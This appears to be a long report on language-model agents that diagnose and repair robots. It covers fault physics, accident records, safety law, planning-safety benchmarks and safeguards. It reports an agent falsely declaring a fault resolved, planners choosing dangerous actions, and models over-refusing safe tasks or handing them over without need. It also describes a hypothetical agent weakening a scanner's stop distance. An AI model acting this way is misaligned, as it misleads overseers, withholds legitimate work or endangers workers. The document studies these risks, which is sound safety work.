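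The stricter check caught most of these partial repairs, but it might miss a fault that shows no symptoms. In some of the tasks, each fault has its own symptom, such as failed deletions or stalled background jobs, so a leftover fault keeps causing visible problems. RoboDx's missing speed cap would cause no symptoms after a restart.

An agent's own check can also mislead it. In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues ran a hidden program that put a database fault back about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault resolved. Each time, it had made a test entry in the database that happened to succeed before the fault returned.

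Removing the fault doesn't always restore normal behaviour, either. In 1,638 runs, the agent carried out every step of the reference repair, but only 59 per cent of these runs passed. Sometimes the agent stopped before a backlog cleared, or left duplicate records that the fault had created. In other runs it made a further change that spoiled a correct repair.

### When restoring service is enough

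During an outage, it often makes sense to restore service before looking for the cause. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) note in *STRATUS* that engineers typically look for root causes later, away from the urgent work. Engineers can restart a program, reverse a recent change, or move jobs off a faulty machine without knowing which part has broken. A warehouse operator could similarly take a drifting robot out of service and give its work to another without diagnosing the fault. The faulty robot would still be available for inspection.

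The Stratus agent undoes a group of repair actions if it scores the failure as more severe afterwards than before. The score is a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy servers. In one of the paper's examples, a faulty software update raises the score from 15 to 30, so the agent reverses it. In another, the score rises from 12 to 18 during the repair but ends at 9, so the agent keeps the changes. However, a fault that causes no alerts, broken guarantees or unhealthy servers adds nothing to the score, so the agent can't use the score to tell whether a repair has left such a fault behind.

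Repairing a system without diagnosing the fault is reasonable if engineers can reverse the repair and would notice the fault recurring before it did much harm. Someone still has to look for the cause, so the agent should save the logs before a restart erases them. Applying several likely corrections at once can also work, as it did for Bonin and colleagues' door-opening robot, but only for faults the agent has thought of.

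Stopping once a repair restores normal behaviour is much harder to justify if the remaining fault could be in a protection such as a speed cap or a safety stop. The robot may work normally until it needs that protection, so the first sign of the fault could be an accident.

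## How can a wrong diagnosis or repair plan make a robot injure someone?

A wrong repair to a warehouse robot can drive 200 kilograms of machinery into a person, whereas a wrong repair to an online shop usually wastes time or loses money or data. Even ordinary repairs, such as raising a setting, silencing a nuisance alarm or restarting a machine, become dangerous when the agent's reasoning is wrong and someone is within the robot's reach.

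Odinokov and Yavorskiy (2026), in *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety*, distinguish harm with a traceable cause from harm that emerges when many robots interact. A collision caused by a sensor failure has a traceable cause, and engineers can often anticipate it by testing. Blockages among warehouse robots that are each working as designed are harder to predict. Most injuries from a wrong diagnosis would have a traceable cause, so engineers can analyze them in advance.

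Odinokov and Yavorskiy also point out that an AI can cause an injury without controlling a robot, by guiding a person through a repair. Suppose an agent tells a technician to remove a faulty motor from a robot's shoulder but doesn't mention that the motor's brake holds up the arm. If the arm weighs 20 kilograms and drops half a metre, it lands with 20 × 9.8 × 0.5 = 98 joules of energy. Switching off the power first would not prevent the drop, because the energy comes from the arm's height.

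### Pushing harder against the wrong problem

In Bonin and colleagues' door-opening task, an agent could mistake a late key turn for a weak push and order a harder push. Some locks in that study needed 700 newtons of force, roughly the weight of a 70-kilogram person.

If someone's hand is between the robot and the door, it bears the whole push for as long as the robot keeps pushing. The harder push also stores energy, because many robot arms yield slightly under load, like a spring. A spring of stiffness k under a force F stores

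energy = F² ÷ (2k)

Suppose the stiffness k is 2,000 newtons per metre. If the agent triples its push from 200 newtons to 600, the stored energy rises ninefold, from 10 joules to 90. When the delayed key turns, the door gives way and this energy throws the door and the arm forward, towards anyone on the other side. Waiting for the key might have been enough to open the door without the extra force.

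### How hard a contact can be

Some robots work beside people without a fence. The specification for them, ISO/TS 15066, limits the force and pressure that a robot may apply to each part of the body, with different limits for a brief blow and a squeeze that traps the person.

The force of a squeeze depends mainly on the robot's motors, so even a very slow robot can crush a hand, while the force of a blow depends on the robot's speed and mass. A robot's kinetic energy is ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. At 1.5 metres per second, a 200-kilogram robot has 225 joules of kinetic energy, as much as a 23-kilogram weight that has fallen one metre.

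If the person is free to move, only part of that energy goes into the contact. For a robot of mass m and a person of mass M, the energy available to compress the body and the robot is ½μv², where μ = mM ÷ (m + M). For a 75-kilogram person, μ is 55 kilograms and the energy is 61 joules. If the person is against a shelf and can't move away, up to the full 225 joules is available. This is a simplification, since a robot usually hits a leg before it moves the rest of the body.

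Suppose a robot hits a part of the body that behaves like a spring of stiffness k. If v is their relative speed and μ is their reduced mass, the body part compresses by a distance x until ½kx² = ½μv², so the peak force, kx, is v√(μk). Doubling the speed quadruples the energy and doubles the peak force, so a contact that just meets the force limit at 0.25 metres per second would reach twice the limit at 0.5 metres per second. An agent that raises a speed setting to fix sluggish movement could therefore exceed the limit without changing any force setting.

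Contact limits are useful for light, slow arms. A heavy robot at walking speed has to stop before it reaches anyone.

### Acting on an old picture of where people are

A robot covers some distance before its brakes act and more while they slow it down:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

The brakes exert a force of mass × deceleration, and this force times the braking distance must equal the kinetic energy, ½mv². The mass cancels, so the braking distance is v² ÷ (2 × deceleration).

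A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 2 metres per second every second, travels 0.56 metres while braking. It can travel much farther than that during the delay before braking starts.

| What decides to stop | Delay (s) | Stopping distance (m) | Gap needed if a person walks towards the robot (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety scanner (assumed delay) | 0.1 | 0.71 | 1.99 |
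| Fast program that watches the scene | 0.24 | 0.92 | 2.41 |
| Quick planner (assumed delay) | 2 | 3.56 | 7.69 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.3 | 7.01 | 14.59 |
| Small model reasoning on the robot's computer | 26 | 39.56 | 79.69 |

*Calculated for a person walking at 1.5 metres per second. The delays of 0.24 and 4.3 seconds are averages from the Tripwire experiments, and 26 seconds is the shortest average delay in Iqbal's live runs.*

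Suppose a pallet blocks the warehouse robot's aisle. The agent diagnoses the blockage correctly and chooses aisle C because a ceiling-camera image shows that it is empty. While the model reasons, a worker walks into aisle C and kneels at a low shelf. A person can walk 39 metres in 26 seconds, so the image gives almost no information about who will be in the aisle when the robot arrives. Whether the worker is hurt then depends on the robot's scanner.

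A model that takes several seconds to respond should therefore not decide when the robot stops for a person. If the robot first detects someone standing 3 metres ahead, it has (3 − 0.56) ÷ 1.5 = 1.6 seconds to start braking. At a slower 0.3 metres per second, it would have 9.9 seconds, provided the person stays still.

The same delay does no harm while the robot is still, or while a faster system can interrupt its movement. A slow model can rank possible causes, choose the next measurement, draft a repair or propose a route. It can also propose that a stopped robot start moving, because a late start only delays the work. But the proposal may be based on an old image, so a faster system has to check the area at the moment the robot moves.

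### Mistaking a safety limit for the fault

A *protective stop* is a stop that a robot's safety system triggers independently of the planner. It interrupts work, so it can look like a fault in the logs.

Suppose workers keep stepping out of an office door and back again at a corner the warehouse robot passes. The robot's scanner stops it whenever something comes within one metre, so it makes 40 protective stops a day there. The ceiling camera takes a picture every ten seconds, but the workers come and go between pictures, so the pictures show an empty corner. The agent concludes that the scanner is oversensitive and reduces its trigger distance to 0.6 metres.

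With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the robot travels 0.15 metres before it starts braking, which leaves 0.45 metres to stop in. If a worker is standing in its path, the robot hits them at √(1.5² − 2 × 2 × 0.45) = 0.67 metres per second, with 45 joules of kinetic energy. At the original setting, it would have stopped 29 centimetres short of the worker.

The agent's check would probably confirm the wrong diagnosis, because the robot would stop less often and deliver more bins, and no alarm would go off until someone was in the way. For most faults, fewer alarms are at least weak evidence of a repair, but here the agent would also see fewer alarms if it had weakened the protection.

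### A leftover fault in an emergency

A repair that changes no safety setting can also leave a danger in place. For example, the agent might correct the drift from a worn tyre by entering a smaller wheel diameter and then close the job, leaving the worn tyre on the robot.

The robot keeps to its lane for weeks, but the worn tyre grips less well. With a full load on a dusty floor, the robot can slow by only 1 metre per second every second. Nobody notices, because it normally brakes gently. Then a worker steps out one metre ahead. The robot needs 1.28 metres to stop instead of 0.71, and it hits the worker at 0.74 metres per second.

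The scanner, the stop command and the distance setting all worked as designed, but the distance was safe only for a robot with good tyres. A heavier load or a smoother floor could also make that distance unsafe, so a deployment shift can make a safety setting wrong even if no component is faulty.

Faults in the protections themselves, such as the missing speed cap in RoboDx, can likewise be present for some time before they cause harm. Investigators may also struggle to connect an accident with a repair that passed every test weeks earlier.

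### Restarting with a person inside

Restarting a robot can kill someone, even though restarting is one of the most common remedies in computer operations and rarely injures anyone there. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) describes a worker who was trying to remove debris from a laser-guided forklift when it reactivated and crushed the worker. In another case, an injection-moulding machine began a new cycle while a worker was on top of the robot looking for maintenance tools. In a third, a robotic platform struck a worker after someone unintentionally tripped a light sensor.

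No language model was involved in these deaths, but an agent could cause a similar one even after a correct diagnosis. Suppose a robot that stacks boxes stops because a piece of plastic film covers a sensor. The agent identifies the blocked sensor and waits for the signal to return. A worker climbs in and pulls off the film. The signal's return is evidence that someone has just been inside, but the agent takes it only as proof that the fault has gone and restarts the robot with the worker still beside it.

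If the agent misdiagnosed the stop as a frozen program, it might restart the robot sooner, while the worker was still reaching for the film. Experience with cloud systems could make the agent more likely to do this, because restarting a cloud system can clear an alert without any diagnosis.

The worker would have little chance to get away. An arm that accelerates from rest at 5 metres per second every second covers its first metre in 0.63 seconds (√(2 × 1 ÷ 5)), and by then it is moving at 3.2 metres per second.

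### What accident records show

Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), searched the official census of fatal work injuries for robot-related deaths and found 41 over 26 years. In 32 of them, the robot made contact with the person while moving under its own power. Stationary robots accounted for 34 deaths and mobile ones for 7.

At least 24 of the 41 cases happened during maintenance. The records describe the task in 17 of these, and in 12 of those 17 the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Cleaning a sensor and looking for a fault are part of diagnosis or its immediate follow-up, so agents are now taking on work that has long been among the most dangerous around robots. Layne's figures don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many hours people spent on each task. But robots normally spend far more time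 producing than under repair, so maintenance is probably much more dangerous per hour than production.

The records mention maintenance in 8 of 19 deaths in the first half of the period and 16 of 22 in the second. Some of this increase may come from better records, since the census allowed much longer descriptions from 2011. The share of records that named the type of robot also rose, from 53 to 91 per cent.

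*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* analysed the severe injuries that employers report to the US workplace safety agency, OSHA. It recommends guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual limbs and extremities, and measures to reduce finger amputations. An agent that checks a camera image for people before restarting a machine could therefore miss the most likely victim, a worker with only a hand inside it.

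These records can't show whether a language model's diagnosis or repair plan has ever injured someone. Layne's data end in 2017, before language-model agents existed. A case would be hard to identify in newer data too, because the census has no separate code for robots. Layne had to search the written descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless". Investigators in Washington State also rely on keyword searches, according to NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety*, which suggests that a standard classification would help. If a technician lost a finger after an agent misdiagnosed a fault, the record might mention the robot and the injury but not the agent's diagnosis. A lack of recorded cases would therefore be very weak evidence that agents are safe.

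### What the standard for industrial robots covers

A new edition of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, came out in early 2025. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for companies that build robots into installations. RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) reports that the new edition includes the rules of ISO/TS 15066 for robots that work beside people. In February 2025, the United States and Canada were preparing their own versions for release later that year.

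ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* explains that the new Part 1 divides robots into two classes and adds a test of the maximum force that a Class I robot can exert. It also adds cybersecurity requirements where they affect safety. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the new Part 1 requires more than 20 safety functions, compared with a few in the 2011 edition. The additional functions should improve protection, but they also give an agent more limits that it could mistake for faults.

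A standard of this kind is not itself a law, although regulators and customers often rely on it. The legal duties come from elsewhere.

### Who may cut the power and restore it

If a machine's unexpected start could injure an employee, US law requires the employer to isolate the machine from its energy supply before anyone services it. OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* sets out the procedure. A worker shuts the machine down, moves a physical device such as a circuit breaker or valve to its safe position, and normally fixes a lock to it. The worker then makes any stored energy safe, which would include the energy of a raised robot arm, and verifies that the isolation worked.

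Push buttons, selector switches and other control circuits don't count as isolation. An agent's command to stop the robot therefore doesn't count either, even if the robot stops. Before power returns, a worker must check that everyone is clear, and the person who fitted each lock must normally be the one to remove it. In the cases of blocked sensors and sudden restarts, this procedure would keep the agent's mistake from restarting the robot, because the robot would have no power.

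The rule also affects how an agent can investigate, because many probes require the robot to move. To run a test mid-repair, workers must clear their tools, get everyone out, remove the locks and restore the power. They must then cut the power and refit the locks before resuming work. A test drive that uses 3 units in RoboDx could take a real repair crew half an hour, and a crew under pressure might be tempted to skip a step.

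Minor adjustments that are a routine part of production are an exception, as long as the employer provides other effective protection. Clearing a small jam may qualify, so an agent that mistook a serious fault for a small jam could lead a worker to rely on the exception.

OSHA defines the "authorized employee" who locks out a machine as a person, and requires that person to know the type and amount of energy in the machine and how to control it. OSHA doesn't specify who must diagnose the fault, but its rule relies on the worker understanding the machine, which is less certain if that understanding comes from an agent. If the agent blames an electrical controller when the fault is in a hydraulic valve, the worker may disconnect the electricity but leave the hydraulic system pressurized.

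This rule dates from 1989 and may change. OSHA (2019) asked for evidence on when control circuits could safely replace physical isolation, and on the hazards of new robots. Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026) reported in July that the agency planned to propose a revision by November 2026, probably covering computer-based controls. A proposal has no legal force until OSHA makes it final. If the final rule accepts some computer-based controls as isolation, employers will have to make sure a repair agent can't operate them.

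### Who may restart a machine or change its limits in Europe

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. Its safety requirements directly address several of the dangerous repairs (European Union, 2026).

A machine may restart after a stop only when someone deliberately operates a control, unless it is in automatic mode and restarting creates no hazard. The operator must be able to check from the control position that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning early enough for people to leave the danger zone or stop the machine from starting.

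The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions as part of a risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, so reducing the scanner's stopping distance to 0.6 metres would break this requirement. A remote supervisor of a self-driving machine may only start it, stop it or move it to a safe position, and so could not use this function to change the robot's speed settings. Even these actions are allowed only when the supervisor can see the working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working.

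The regulation defines operators and supervisors as people, and operators include anyone who installs, runs, adjusts, maintains or repairs a machine. It therefore treats repair as human work. It requires automated machines to have a connection for fault-finding equipment, but the maintenance requirements don't specify who or what must interpret the readings.

An agent that a warehouse buys separately and plugs into that connection is not a person, and it is not clearly part of the machine. The rules still apply in part, because they require that connecting another device to a machine, even remotely, not create a hazard. The manufacturer would have to consider what commands such an agent might send. But the requirement doesn't cover whether the agent's diagnosis is right, so a technician could still receive a wrong diagnosis even if the connection itself is harmless.

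In July 2026, the European Union moved the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from its general AI law to the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must write these requirements, which are to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that their effect will depend on the details, and that no harmonised standards for AI in machinery exist yet under the regulation. The requirements will cover AI that serves as a safety component of a machine, or that is itself a machine under the regulation. An agent that only advises a technician may fall outside both categories, even if the technician relies on its advice to decide which parts are safe to touch.

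## How often do language-model planners choose dangerous actions?

Most of the injuries described above begin with a planner choosing a dangerous action. Researchers measure how often this happens by giving planners ordinary tasks that contain a hazard and counting the dangerous plans.

*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 12,279 such tasks called DESPITE. A language model turned collections of household chores, a database of social norms and US hospital injury records into planning tasks. People then reviewed every task that passed the automatic checks and rejected about a third.

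### A knife, a child and a drawer

In one example, a robot is told to put down a knife while a child is nearby. The request is harmless, so a filter for harmful requests would let it through. The robot could achieve the goal by putting the knife on the table, but the child could then reach it. Shutting the knife in a drawer would achieve the same goal safely.

DESPITE treats each danger as a condition on the state of the world. Putting the knife on the table is dangerous if "child near table" is true, and harmless otherwise. A counter, d, starts at 0 and changes with each action:

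d after the action = d before the action + δ, if the action's danger condition is true at that moment

Here δ is the size of the danger. If the condition is false, d stays the same. A plan is safe if it reaches the goal and d is still 0 at the end.

The model receives the goal, the available actions and the facts of the scene, including "child near table". It does not receive the danger conditions, so it has to infer them. An ordinary program then checks the plan step by step and, unlike a language model acting as judge, always gives the same plan the same verdict.

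The program calculates three measures:

- *Feasibility* is the share of plans that reach the goal, safely or not.
- *Safety* is the share that reach the goal without triggering a danger.
- *Safety intention* is the share that avoid danger, whether or not they would work. To calculate it, the program pretends that each action's requirements are met and skips any action that doesn't exist.

| Plan | Feasible | Safe | Safety intention |
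|---|---|---|---|
| Put the knife on the table | yes | no | no |
| Open the drawer, put the knife in, close the drawer | yes | yes | yes |
| Put the knife in the drawer without opening it | no | no | yes |

*The first two plans come from Zhang and colleagues. The third is an invented variant.*

### Good planners, dangerous plans

Zhang and colleagues tested 23 models, the newest from late 2025, on 1,044 tasks that had been difficult for an earlier panel of seven models.

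| Model | Feasibility | Safety | Safety intention | Feasible plans that were safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.6 | 71.3 | 71.6 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 99.5 | 81.0 | 81.4 | 81.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 99.3 | 56.3 | 56.9 | 56.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0 | 44.8 | 50.3 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 52.5 | 21.6 | 52.0 | 41.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5 | 0.0 | 41.4 | 0.0 |

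*Percentages, from Zhang and colleagues. Gemini's safety score is calculated from its separate scores on physical and social dangers.*

Gemini 3 Pro, the best planner, failed to produce a working plan on only 0.4 per cent of tasks but produced a dangerous plan on 28.3 per cent. The paper also gives the dangerous share as 28.7 per cent, but that figure includes the 0.4 per cent of plans that didn't work.

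Some of the dangers are social, such as a delivery robot interrupting a church service. On the 781 tasks with physical dangers, 12.7 per cent of GPT-5's plans were dangerous, compared with 26.6 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 37.6 per cent for DeepSeek with reasoning.

These figures don't measure how often a robot would do something dangerous in normal work, because every DESPITE task contains a hazard and has a dangerous plan that works, and these tasks were among the hardest. But even on a sample of 100 easier tasks, two large models that had played no part in the main test often failed to produce safe, working plans. Kimi K2 succeeded on only 60 per cent of them and Mistral Large on 64 per cent.

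### Do better planners avoid more danger?

Among the 18 open models, feasibility ranged from 0.4 to 99.3 per cent, while safety intention ranged only from 38 to 57 per cent. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with increases of 26.8 percentage points in feasibility and 4.5 points in safety intention.

Zhang and colleagues found that, across all 23 models,

safety ≈ feasibility × safety intention

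For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the product is 0.930 × 0.503, or 46.8 per cent, and the measured safety was 44.8 per cent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger open models produce more safe plans mainly because more of their plans work, not because they are better at avoiding danger.

The formula is less informative than it looks, because safety is by definition feasibility times the share of *feasible* plans that are safe. The approximation is therefore good only if a model's working plans avoid danger about as often as its plans in general. This must be true of a nearly perfect planner, because almost all its plans work, but the approximation is less accurate for weaker planners. For Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 27.3 per cent, but the measured safety was 21.6 per cent, because only 41 per cent of its working plans avoided danger, compared with about 64 per cent of its failed ones.

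A failed plan may avoid danger by accident. For example, if none of its actions exist, the program skips them all and no danger occurs. In that case the measure overstates how well weak models avoid danger, and awareness of danger may improve with model size more than the scores do. Alternatively, safe plans may fail more often because they tend to be longer. In a manual check of 50 plans, reviewers always agreed with the program about whether the model had tried to avoid the danger, which favours the second explanation.

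Reasoning before answering did not reliably make models safer. It raised DeepSeek-V3.2's feasibility from 51 to 99 per cent, but its safety intention only from 46 to 57 per cent. Three proprietary reasoning models scored much higher on safety intention, at 71 to 81 per cent. Their developers haven't published enough about their training to explain why.

### Extra steps and irrelevant options

A safe plan often needs an action that the goal doesn't require. For example, a kitchen robot can salt a dish without first checking how salty it is, and a technician can remove a motor without first supporting the arm. In DESPITE, models failed to plan safely more often when a safe plan needed more of these extra actions, but the number of extra actions had almost no effect on whether they reached the goal. This is a bad sign for repair plans, because precautions such as isolating the power are also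 extra actions.

Most DESPITE tasks list few actions that the robot doesn't need. In a separate experiment on 50 tasks, Zhang and colleagues added between 2 and 64 unneeded actions unrelated to the danger. Averaged over seven models, feasibility fell by 15.0 percentage points, safety by 18.6 and safety intention by 10.9. GPT-5 mini still reached the goal almost every time, but its safety intention fell by 24.4 points, a decline that checking only whether its plans worked would have missed. A real repair agent may have dozens of commands available, so the main DESPITE scores probably overstate how well it would plan.

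### Proceed, take precautions or call a person

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), published in November, tested newer models and gave them more responses to choose from. It has 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of two to eight images. The model can proceed, proceed with precautions, ask a question or refuse. In the sequences, it can also recover from a failure by itself or hand over to a person.

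An answer counts as fully correct only if the model chooses the right response, identifies the hazard and proposes a suitable next action. For instance, if a robot is about to pass someone a knife with the blade pointing towards them, the model must identify the blade's direction as the hazard. GPT-5 judged the explanations and actions, and it agreed with human experts on about 93 per cent of sampled answers.

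| Model | Fully correct | Proceeded when it should have intervened | Held back when it could have proceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1 / 61.5 | 4.6 / 3.4 | 49.2 / 42.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8 / 57.2 | 6.5 / 7.0 | 41.7 / 26.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.5 / 52.8 | 5.2 / 10.2 | 47.0 / 31.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 37.3 / 13.1 | 64.7 / 23.2 | 1.9 / 47.4 |

*Percentages, single images / sequences, from Cui and colleagues. To intervene here means to refuse, ask, take precautions or hand over.*

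The strongest models were much more likely to hold back from a safe task than to ignore a hazard completely, which they rarely did. Older models also held back from safe tasks. *MADRA* (Wang, Zhao and Zhang, 2025) found that prompting GPT-4 to reason about safety made it refuse 85 per cent of unsafe tasks, but also up to 40 per cent of safe ones.

Models that decide to take precautions don't always propose adequate ones. In sequences where Opus and Astra had correctly decided to take precautions and identified the hazard, their proposed handling was still wrong 20.2 and 27.1 per cent of the time, respectively. The marking was lenient, because an answer could pass with only half of the listed precautions, so a passing repair plan might leave out switching off the power.

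The choice between recovering and handing over to a person most resembles a repair agent's work. Opus called a person in 22.2 per cent of the cases where a robot could safely have recovered by itself. In the 53 cases that needed a person, Opus tried to recover in 3 (5.7 per cent) and simply carried on in 2 (3.8 per cent). The open model Qwen3.5-35B tried to recover in 84.9 per cent of the cases that needed a person.

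Cui and colleagues also trained the small Qwen3.5-4B model on safety examples. It stopped attempting recoveries when a person was needed, but its rate of unnecessary handovers rose from 7.1 to 55.6 per cent. These handovers are also a safety risk, because they send people to work close to robots that didn't need help.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model, scored 57.4 per cent with the full image sequences, 43.1 per cent with only the latest image of each sequence, and 44.4 per cent with the earlier images in the wrong order. A planner that sees only the current photograph may therefore miss a hazard that is building up.

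The images come from a video generator because staging such hazards would be unsafe. The model answers without controlling anything, so an answer that describes the right precautions doesn't show that the robot would carry them out.

### Knowing the hazard but misjudging the action

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark from Google DeepMind's robotics team that tests knowledge of hazards separately from judgement about actions. Its 319 written scenarios are based on US hospital records. In one, a three-year-old has a grandmother's pill in his mouth. The model must name the likely injury, then judge how a proposed action, such as alerting the grandmother, would change the risk.

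GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 named the likely injury 92.3 per cent of the time on average. The best models correctly judged how the action would affect the risk only 74 per cent of the time, and how severe an injury would be after the action 66 per cent of the time. A planner that can list the dangers of a repair may therefore still misjudge whether a particular step makes them worse.

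Another part of the benchmark tests whether models respect a robot's physical limits. A model might be told that its robot can't lift more than 20 kilograms, then asked to point out the objects in an image that the robot can safely lift. Depending on the model, between 38.6 and 75 per cent of answers broke the stated limit. Gripper limits were among the hardest for the best models. So a warehouse that fits its robots with a new gripper can't assume that the planner will work out what they can safely hold, even if the instructions describe the gripper correctly.

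Training on only 200 extra examples helped on this part, and the team's own robotics model then broke the limits less often than any other model. The test images were generated the same way as the training images, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

### Hazards that appear during the task

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether planners notice new hazards, which a fixed scene can't do. It uses a household simulator in which the model chooses one action at a time and sees updated images after each. In one of the 161 scenarios, the robot has to put an apple on a plate but discovers that the plate is dirty only after opening the cabinet. In others, the robot creates the hazard itself, for example by turning on a stove.

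The benchmark checks whether each precaution is in place when it is needed. If the robot puts the apple on the dirty plate and then wipes the plate, the final scene looks fine, but the benchmark counts the plan as unsafe. Isolating the power after opening a machine to repair it is unsafe for the same reason.

| Model | General reminder | Told to list the risks first | Told the exact safety conditions |
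|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 / 33.8 | 53.8 / 33.8 | 76.3 / 67.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8 / 42.5 | 75.0 / 52.5 | 66.3 / 58.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3 / 38.8 | 56.3 / 33.8 | 83.8 / 66.3 |

*Percentage of tasks completed / completed safely, from Lu and colleagues.*

When given only a general reminder to consider hazards, GPT-4o completed 81.3 per cent of the tasks but only 33.8 per cent safely. It took 81.5 per cent of the precautions, such as turning off the stove, that were needed after a risky action, but only 16.7 per cent of those needed before one. A precaution taken after the action may come too late to prevent an injury.

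Telling the models the exact safety conditions raised the share of tasks they completed safely by 16 to 34 percentage points. The models therefore had more trouble noticing what could go wrong than following a rule they were given. An engineer can write the rules in advance for a familiar repair, but when a fault is new, nobody may know which precautions the repair needs.

These are old models, and newer ones would probably do better. Only the robot's own actions change the scene in the simulator, so it also omits important changes such as a person walking in.

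ASIMOV-2.0 includes 287 short generated videos with people and movement, in which the model has to identify the last moment when a robot could have prevented an injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were off by 0.75 seconds on average and within half a second in 56 per cent of the videos. The warehouse robot covers 1.1 metres in 0.75 seconds at its usual speed of 1.5 metres per second. The models could also study the whole video, including what happened after that moment, which a robot on a warehouse floor could not do.

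In July 2026, Google DeepMind released a newer planning model for robots. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reported that the model stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby, resumed only once the area was clear, and outperformed other leading models at detecting people and following safety instructions. Google DeepMind released a benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, with the model. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), it tests whether a planner refuses unsafe commands and asks for human help when uncertain. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it also tests whether the planner stops the robot after a hardware fault or when someone comes too close. The benchmark is closer to a repair agent's situation than the household tests are.

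A safety stop that depends on the planner fails if the planner doesn't detect the person. Google DeepMind doesn't present the feature as a substitute for ordinary safety equipment. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the feature as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", and its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the model where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone.

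### Tests on physical robots

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) compared models' responses to five unsafe instructions in text, in simulation and on a real two-armed robot. It found that models that refused an instruction in text did not reliably refuse it when controlling a robot. Some of the instructions sound harmless but are dangerous because of the object involved, such as putting a can on a burner when the can contains compressed air.

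*Inspect Robots* (2026) tested six recent models on four of these instructions. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to stab a doll in most trials. The refusals are encouraging, but a knife beside a doll is an obvious hazard, and few dangerous repairs look like an attack.

*LEASH* (2026) tested models with an added safeguard. Astra, Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon each caused no harm in 13 runs on a real robot, but with so few runs, each model's true rate of harm could still be as high as about 20 per cent. Grok 4.7 caused harm in 5 of its 13 runs, partly because its movements were unstable. It hit the table and a camera on the robot's wrist. A model with a safe plan can therefore still cause harm if it also controls the robot's movements and does so badly.

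### A repair that becomes dangerous after planning

None of these benchmarks starts with a fault that the planner has to diagnose and repair, but DESPITE's way of describing danger also applies to repairs. For example, restarting the box-stacking robot with the blocked sensor is dangerous if "person inside" is true. DESPITE would include that fact in the model's input and test whether the model's plan accounted for it. A real agent might not have that fact, so even a planner with a perfect DESPITE score could restart the robot with a worker inside.

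The fact can also become true after the agent has checked it, for example if a worker climbs in while a proposed restart awaits approval. DESPITE would count that plan as safe, because only the robot's actions change its scenes. IS-Bench has the same limitation. EmbodiSafety's sequences show hazards developing, but the scene doesn't change while the model reasons. The rates of dangerous plans in these tests therefore exclude danger from delay, and a planner working among moving people could have a higher rate.

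## Which safeguards stop a wrong repair plan?

Because planners sometimes choose dangerous actions, developers put safeguards between the plan and the machine. A safeguard may check the plan in advance, screen individual actions, undo a repair that makes things worse, limit the number of attempts, restrict what the planner controls, or ask a person. Most of these safeguards depend on a description of the system, and an outdated description can cause errors in both the safeguard and the planner.

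### Proving that a repair works

Formal verification checks every situation that a model of the world allows, not just those someone has tested. *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies it to repairs that a language model writes for a robot.

In one example, a robot carries a cup from a loading table to an assembly table. An empty cup must never enter the assembly area, and the robot's program assumes that a cup can become empty only while it stands on a table. But the cup becomes empty in the robot's gripper, halfway to the assembly table. The robot's existing skill would carry the empty cup into the assembly area, and the robot has no skill for turning back.

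OpenAI's o1-preview receives a plain-language description of the workspace, the rules and the broken assumption, and proposes new skills. A checking program relaxes that assumption, adds the new skills and treats the task as a game between the robot and its surroundings. The repair passes only if the robot can obey every safety rule and keep reaching its goals, whatever the surroundings do within the remaining assumptions. If the repair fails, the program sends the model the reason, for example that a new skill would drive the robot into an obstacle. The model can then try again, for up to five rounds.

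In three runs for each of 12 broken assumptions, the method found a repair that passed in 35 of the 36 runs, compared with 26 without the explanations of failure and 20 without the plain-language descriptions. In the smallest workspace, it took 92 seconds on average, compared with 144 for an older method that used no language model. The older method did not finish within 50 minutes in the larger workspaces.

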